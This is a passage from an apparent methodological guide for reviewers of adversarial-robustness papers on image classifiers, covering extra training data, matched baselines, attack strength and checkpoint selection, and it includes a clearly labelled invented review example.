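Two further tests would be more informative. The first is to run the search again on the improved model. The stored prompts worked on the old version, so reusing them resembles a transfer attack, while a new search can look for weaknesses that remain. The second is to use prompts that different people wrote by a different method, preferably after the developer had finished training. Radford and colleagues also relied on dates when they treated two test sets with newer content as certain to be free of overlap.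 Prompts written after training cannot have been copied into the training data, but their style may still be familiar to the model, so they must also be of a different kind.

A defence may score lower on new prompts because they are harder, so a lower score does not prove that it trained on the public benchmark. Comparing the drop with that of a reference model largely cancels out the difference in difficulty, as it does with a new image test set. Here, the reference is a model with known training data. The test also needs harmless prompts, because a classifier that blocks everything would get a perfect score on hostile ones.

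### A claim about a system and a claim about a method

When a model's training data is private, anyone with the weights and the test can still check a claim about the model itself, such as "This model classifies 60% of these images correctly." Testing a claim about the training method, such as "This training method makes models more robust," requires comparing the model with one trained on the same data in a different way, which may not exist. Without the data, outsiders can't train that second model or tell how much of the gap between two published scores comes from the method and how much from the data.

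The claim about the system may be enough for someone who only wants to use a model. A company choosing between two screening classifiers can test both on its own recent prompts and pick the better one without knowing how either was trained. The result holds for similar prompts, provided the developers have not trained on the test prompts and do not change the classifiers afterwards.

The claim must also include what access the tester had to the model. Wang, Jia and colleagues measured about 30% accuracy for the 50-layer CLIP network under attacks that used only its outputs, and 0% under attacks that used its gradients. If OpenAI had kept CLIP's weights private as well as its data, outsiders could have run only the weaker kind of attack, and the network would have looked considerably more robust.

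Researchers can still test some claims about methods when both systems start from the same model, even if its training data is undisclosed. Radford and colleagues fitted a new final classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, while average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. CLIP's 400 million training pairs were the same before and after, so they cannot explain the difference, and the comparison is a fair test of that one step. It does not show that the step would have the same effect on another model. A model trained on different data might gain less accuracy on ImageNet or lose more on drawings.

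## What should a reviewer check before accepting a headline figure?

A reviewer should find out what data produced the headline score, then ask for a matched baseline, a comparison model with the same data condition, architecture and training budget. Without one, the reviewer can tell how robust the finished model is, but not whether the proposed method made it so. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, since comparing a score with earlier results takes a minute and reading the code perhaps an hour, whereas a new training run can take the authors days.

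### Is the score plausible without extra data?

The highest CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench with neither an extra-data flag nor a note about generated images scores 58.09%. Outside the leaderboard, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) report a higher score of 60.07% in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, for a WideResNet-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone. They averaged the weights over recent training steps and used CutMix, an augmentation that replaces part of one training image with part of another. They tested the model with both AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, so a weak attack doesn't explain the score. Croce and colleagues note that this combination sometimes gives slightly lower scores than AutoAttack alone.

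A limited search found no later result above 60.07% without extra data. The leaderboard therefore understates by about two points what training methods have achieved on CIFAR-10 alone. Smaller networks need a lower reference figure:

| Architecture | Highest score found without extra data (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.48 | RobustBench |
| WideResNet-28-10 | about 57.5 | Baseline of 54.4 plus the gain from CutMix |
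| WideResNet-34-10 | 58.04 | RobustBench |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 60.07 | Rebuffi and colleagues |

Suppose a paper reports 64% robust accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10 without describing the training data. That is more than six points above the reference figure. Extra data is the most likely explanation because few other changes have so large an effect, but a weaker attack or a smaller perturbation limit could also be responsible.

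The reviewer should still ask a question rather than reject the paper. Before 2021, three papers had found that heavier augmentation did not improve robust accuracy, and the record without extra data was 57.14%. Rebuffi and colleagues then used augmentation to beat that record by 2.93 points. A reviewer who treated the old record as a ceiling would have rejected a correct result. The reference figures may also be out of date, since according to *VanillaBench* the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

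A model that scores below the reference figure may still have been trained on extra data. The WideResNet-28-10 pre-trained on ImageNet, for example, scores below it.

### Trace every source of data

The next step is to find out what training data was used to produce the figure. The table puts questions about images before questions about other models, because the answers about images often show which models to ask about.

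| Check | What to ask | Where to look | What answer suffices | What to request otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External images | Did training use real images from outside the benchmark's training set? | Dataset line, data loader | "None", or the collection, the number of images and how the authors selected them | A list of the image files that the training code opens |
| Generated images | How many, from which generator, and what was its training data? | Appendix, mixing ratio in the configuration, "ddpm" or "edm" in file names | The number, the generator and its full training data, including any pre-trained parts | The generator's training data, or a statement that it is unknown |
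| Labelling models | Which model labelled or selected the added images? | Preparation scripts, label files | The model and its training data | The same details, and the model's accuracy on the benchmark |
| Pre-trained weights | Did training start from random weights? | Starting checkpoint in the configuration | "Yes", or the checkpoint and the data behind it | A run from random weights, or a baseline from the same checkpoint |
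| Teachers and ensemble members | Did another network supply outputs, features or predictions? | Loss function, model code, checkpoint name | Every such network, with its data condition | The base network's own score under the same attack |
| Screening | How did the authors compare added images with the test set? | Preparation scripts, appendix | The distance measure, the threshold and the number removed | Scores without the test images that have close matches, for the model and its baseline |
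| Results table | Does every row state its data condition? | Table and caption | Separate columns for external and generated data, with notes on inherited data | A corrected table |

The configuration file lists the training settings, and the data loader is the code that opens the images and assembles the batches. Both often contain details that the paper omits. When Pang, Yang and colleagues compared the settings of 21 earlier methods in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), they had to take some settings from the authors' code.

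A reviewer should check the data loader for a second source of images, whose name may not reveal what the images are. For one experiment in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) took 500,000 external images from a code repository called "semisup-adv". They identify the source in a footnote, but someone who saw only the repository's name in a script would not know that the images came from Tiny Images. A checkpoint name ending in "extra" or "ddpm" is also a good reason to ask about extra data, though extra data may have been used even if the name has neither ending.

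A reviewer can check the number of steps per epoch in the training logs. With 50,000 images and a batch size of 128, one epoch takes 391 steps, so a higher count suggests additional images. A normal count doesn't rule them out. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (2024), for example, measures training in "CIFAR-equivalent epochs", which contain as many images as one pass through CIFAR-10 even when most of those images are generated.

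A paper can disclose its use of extra data in one sentence. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) states, "No generated data or extra data was used." This settles the question of added images, but a reviewer may still want to confirm that training started from random weights and involved no teacher model.

Papers that use generated images need to give more detail. *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (2024) reduced five million images released by Wang and colleagues to two million, keeping the classes balanced. Readers know exactly which images these are, but they need the earlier paper to find out what the generator was trained on. The main text of *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) names the generator, EDM, but says only that the number of images depends on the number of training epochs, and refers readers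 to an appendix for details. If the number of images differs between models, each row of the results table should include it.

Authors can also honestly answer "unknown" if, for example, they used a commercial generator whose training data is unpublished. They should then say so in the results table, and they can't claim that the model used no external data.

Screening matters most for external photographs, since close matches from a generator trained only on the benchmark's training set need not involve a leak.

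The results table in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) has a useful layout. It has a column for extra data and separately marks methods that used synthetic images, so anyone who copies a row is more likely to include what data the method used.

### Ask for a matched baseline

Disclosure alone doesn't show how much the method contributed. Let $s(\text{new}, D)$ be the robust accuracy of the proposed method with extra data $D$, and $s(\text{old}, D)$ that of the method it is meant to improve on. Two differences would each be a fair estimate of the method's gain:

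$$M_D = s(\text{new}, D) - s(\text{old}, D), \qquad M_0 = s(\text{new}, \varnothing) - s(\text{old}, \varnothing).$$

The comparison to avoid is $s(\text{new}, D) - s(\text{old}, \varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means no extra data. This difference mixes the gain from the method with the gain from the data.

If the headline score depends on extra data, the gain measured with that data, $M_D$, supports it directly. The new method has already been trained with $D$, so measuring $M_D$ only requires training the old method in the same way. Estimating $M_0$ requires running the new method without the extra data, which is often less work because published scores for the old method may already exist. The two gains can differ considerably, as they did for AWP. A paper that claims its method helps in general should report both.

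*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows how much extra training data can change a headline figure. Its WideResNet-70-16 reached 60.07% with no added images, 63.58% with images from a diffusion model and 66.56% with external images. A competing method at 62% would beat only the first of these scores.

Authors can reasonably copy a baseline from another paper instead of training it if they follow the same protocol. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) retrains no earlier methods, but it follows an existing benchmark's protocol exactly, including the network, number of epochs and rule for choosing a checkpoint. Without such a protocol, suitable scores are hard to find. When *VanillaBench* looked for ordinary classifiers to compare with 186 robust models, it found published scores for the exact architecture in only 90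 cases and had to use a related architecture for 94 others.

Matched baselines are easiest to produce for components added to an existing network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares a ResNet-18 with and without its new component under the same adversarial training method. If the rest of the training is also identical, the data cannot explain the difference.

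### Check the other conditions

A baseline with the same data can still be unfair if something else differs.

**Perturbation size.** Seven CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench used a limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255. Pang and colleagues report scores for seven pairs of TRADES models with the same settings but different limits. Those with the smaller limit scored about 0.3 points higher on average, with differences ranging from −0.3 to 0.8 points. The effect is usually small compared with that of external data, but some published gains from new methods are no larger. Reviewers can usually find the limit in the evaluation script, and correcting the score requires rerunning the attack but not retraining the model.

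A reviewer should ask for AutoAttack results on all 10,000 test images. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one method scored 51.31% against a 50-step PGD attack but 42.43% against AutoAttack. A weaker attack can also hide a loss of robustness. When Pang and colleagues tried a training method that sometimes ends the attack on a training image early, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points under a ten-step attack but by 2.5 under AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on only 1,024 images. For a score near 60%, a sample of that size has a standard error of 1.5 points, three times that of the full test set. A defence with unusual components also needs attacks designed for it, as the checklist by Carlini and colleagues advises.

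The baseline should have the same depth and width as the proposed model, and the same activation function unless the paper is testing that. Any added network counts towards model size.

Reviewers should check how much training compute each result used, because researchers often train models for longer when they add data. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* uses 100 epochs with batches of 128 images when it adds no data to CIFAR-10. With a million generated images, it uses 800 CIFAR-equivalent epochs and batches of 1,024. Both schedules update the weights about 39,000 times, but the longer one processes eight times as many images. Each result can be compared with baselines trained on the same schedule, but the difference between the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the generated images.

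Pang and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19% by changing only the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights from growing large. The 21 methods in their survey used three different weight decay values. If an old baseline uses a poor value, a new method can look several points better than it is, even when both train on the same images. Authors should therefore tune the baseline as carefully as their own method.

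A reviewer should ask how many models the authors trained and whether the score is an average or the best result. The base method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift* lost its robustness during training in about half the runs. Reporting only the successful runs of such a method would make it look much more reliable than it is.

### Which images chose the checkpoint?

Adversarially trained networks overfit, so the choice of checkpoint can matter about as much as external data. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 56.8% at the best checkpoint and 48.6% at the end of training. Comparing a new method's best checkpoint with a baseline's last one can therefore show a large gain even if the method is no better.

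Stopping early is good practice, but the authors should not choose the stopping point with the test set. Let $R_{\text{test}}(t)$ and $R_{\text{val}}(t)$ be the robust accuracy of checkpoint $t$ on the test images and on a set of validation images held back from training. The two possible scores are

$$\max_t R_{\text{test}}(t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{test}}(t^*), \quad t^* = \arg\max_t R_{\text{val}}(t).$$

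The left-hand score can never be lower than the right-hand one, and it uses information about the test set. Rice and colleagues found that the published TRADES result relied on a checkpoint chosen for its performance on the test set.

The inflation from choosing a checkpoint on the test set can be small. In one experiment, a small network had a robust accuracy of 53.1% when its checkpoint was chosen using 1,000 held-back training images, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set. A reviewer should ask for a correction, but choosing on the test set is unlikely to explain a lead of several points if the baseline's checkpoint was chosen the same way.

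Reviewers should check how the reported checkpoint was chosen, particularly for models trained with external data. In one experiment by Rice and colleagues with external images, robust accuracy kept fluctuating late in training. The best checkpoint reached 59.8%, while the last five epochs averaged 52.9%. Much of this gap came from real differences between checkpoints, so a validation set could also have found a good one. But the selection rule matters more when checkpoints vary more.

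The training script or log should show which images the authors used to monitor training. Naming a held-out set and its size is enough, such as the 1,024 images that Rebuffi and colleagues used. If the authors held nothing back, the reviewer can ask for the last checkpoint's score, which needs no new training. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports scores for both the best and the final checkpoint of its method and baselines, so readers can see how much the score depends on the choice of checkpoint.

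If the image generator learned from all 50,000 training images, some generated images may resemble the ones held out for validation, making validation accuracy slightly too high. The team might then choose a slightly worse checkpoint, but this doesn't leak information about the test set.

### An invented submission

The following paper, its authors' replies and all its scores are invented. Only the AWP score and the reference figure for WideResNet-28-10 are real.

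The abstract reports that a new loss function gives a WideResNet-28-10 a robust accuracy of 64.1% on CIFAR-10, "7.9 points above AWP". The dataset line reads "We train on CIFAR-10". The results table lists AWP at 56.2% and the new method at 64.1%, with no column for training data.

The reviewer first compares the score with the reference figure of about 57.5% and finds that the score is 6.6 points higher. The appendix lists a batch size of 1,024 and 800 epochs, which is unusual for training on CIFAR-10 alone. The configuration contains a mixing ratio of 0.3 and a checkpoint name ending in "edm1m". The training log shows that the authors tested every checkpoint on the test set.

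The reviewer writes: "The configuration suggests that you used a million generated images. Please state their source, the generator's training data, and any labelling model, pre-trained weights or teacher you used. Please also train your TRADES baseline on the same images with the same schedule, and run both methods again without the generated images. In all runs, please choose checkpoints using held-out training images."

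The authors confirm that they used one million images from an EDM generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. They had considered the images a form of augmentation. They used no other models, and they supply the missing scores, each averaged over three runs:

| | No generated images (%) | One million generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.4 | 63.2 |
| New loss | 55.1 | 63.9 |
| Gain from the new loss | 0.7 | 0.7 |

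The original lead over AWP now splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{7.9}_{\text{headline lead}} = \underbrace{0.7}_{\text{new loss}} + \underbrace{0.2}_{\text{choice of checkpoint and run}} + \underbrace{7.0}_{\text{images, schedule and other differences}}.$$

The gain of 0.7 points has a standard error of about 0.35, given run-to-run variation of 0.2 points and the usual uncertainty from the test images. The new loss probably helps a little, and about equally in both data conditions.

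The reviewer recommends acceptance if the authors revise the abstract to claim a gain of 0.7 points over a matched baseline and state in the results table which training data each row used. The paper can still report 63.9% as the finished model's score. If the authors had declined to supply a baseline, the reviewer should have rejected the claim about the loss function, even though nothing suggested that the score was wrong.

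### A model data statement

The authors of the invented paper could have prevented the whole exchange with a short paragraph:

> The training set contained 48,976 CIFAR-10 training images; the remaining 1,024 were used only to choose the checkpoint. It also contained one million generated images, 100,000 per class, from an EDM model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and no other data. Each generated image was labelled with the class requested from the generator, without a labelling model. No external images, pre-trained weights, teachers or ensemble members were used. The test set was used only for the final evaluation, and the generated images were not screened for near-duplicates of test images. Every baseline in a row marked "1M" used the same images, network and schedule.

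The disclosure statement also lists the categories of extra data that were not used, because if one were left out, a reader couldn't tell whether it was unused or just not mentioned. It also states that nobody screened the generated images, which is more useful than omitting the point. For a model trained on the benchmark alone, two sentences of disclosure would be enough.

### What these requests cost the authors

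A data statement takes almost no effort, since the authors already know what they used, but training new baselines can require a lot of computation. Rebuffi and colleagues needed an average of 2.5 hours on 32 specialised processor cores to train a WideResNet-28-10 without added images. Four such runs, enough for a table like the one above, would take about ten hours on that hardware, and three repetitions of each would take thirty. The schedule with generated images may be several times longer. Authors with one or two graphics cards may not manage this during a short review period. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* reports no standard deviations for its WideResNets, citing the amount of computation adversarial training requires.

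A reviewer can reduce the compute needed by asking for the comparison on a smaller network. Rice and colleagues ran their experiments with an 18-layer network on a single consumer graphics card. A gain on a small network might not carry over to a large one, but it is much better evidence than a comparison between different data conditions. Reviewers should not ask a team to repeat a run the size of the CIFAR-10 record. If even a small comparison would take too much compute, the authors can drop the claim about the method and report only the finished model's robustness.

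Tiny Images has been withdrawn, so a reviewer should not tell authors to train on it to match an older model. Authors can instead train both methods on CIFAR-10 alone or on the same generated images. If they did use Tiny Images, they need to say so, and a second result without it would give later teams something they can reproduce. The conference's ethics process should decide whether the use was acceptable. Treating every disclosed use as grounds for rejection would discourage disclosure.

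A licence can prevent authors from sharing images, but it rarely prevents them from naming the collection and saying how many images it contributed. If a contract forbids even that, they can still describe the type of source, explain how they screened the images against the test set, and report the method's score without the extra data. That score matters most because other researchers can check it without access to the private data.
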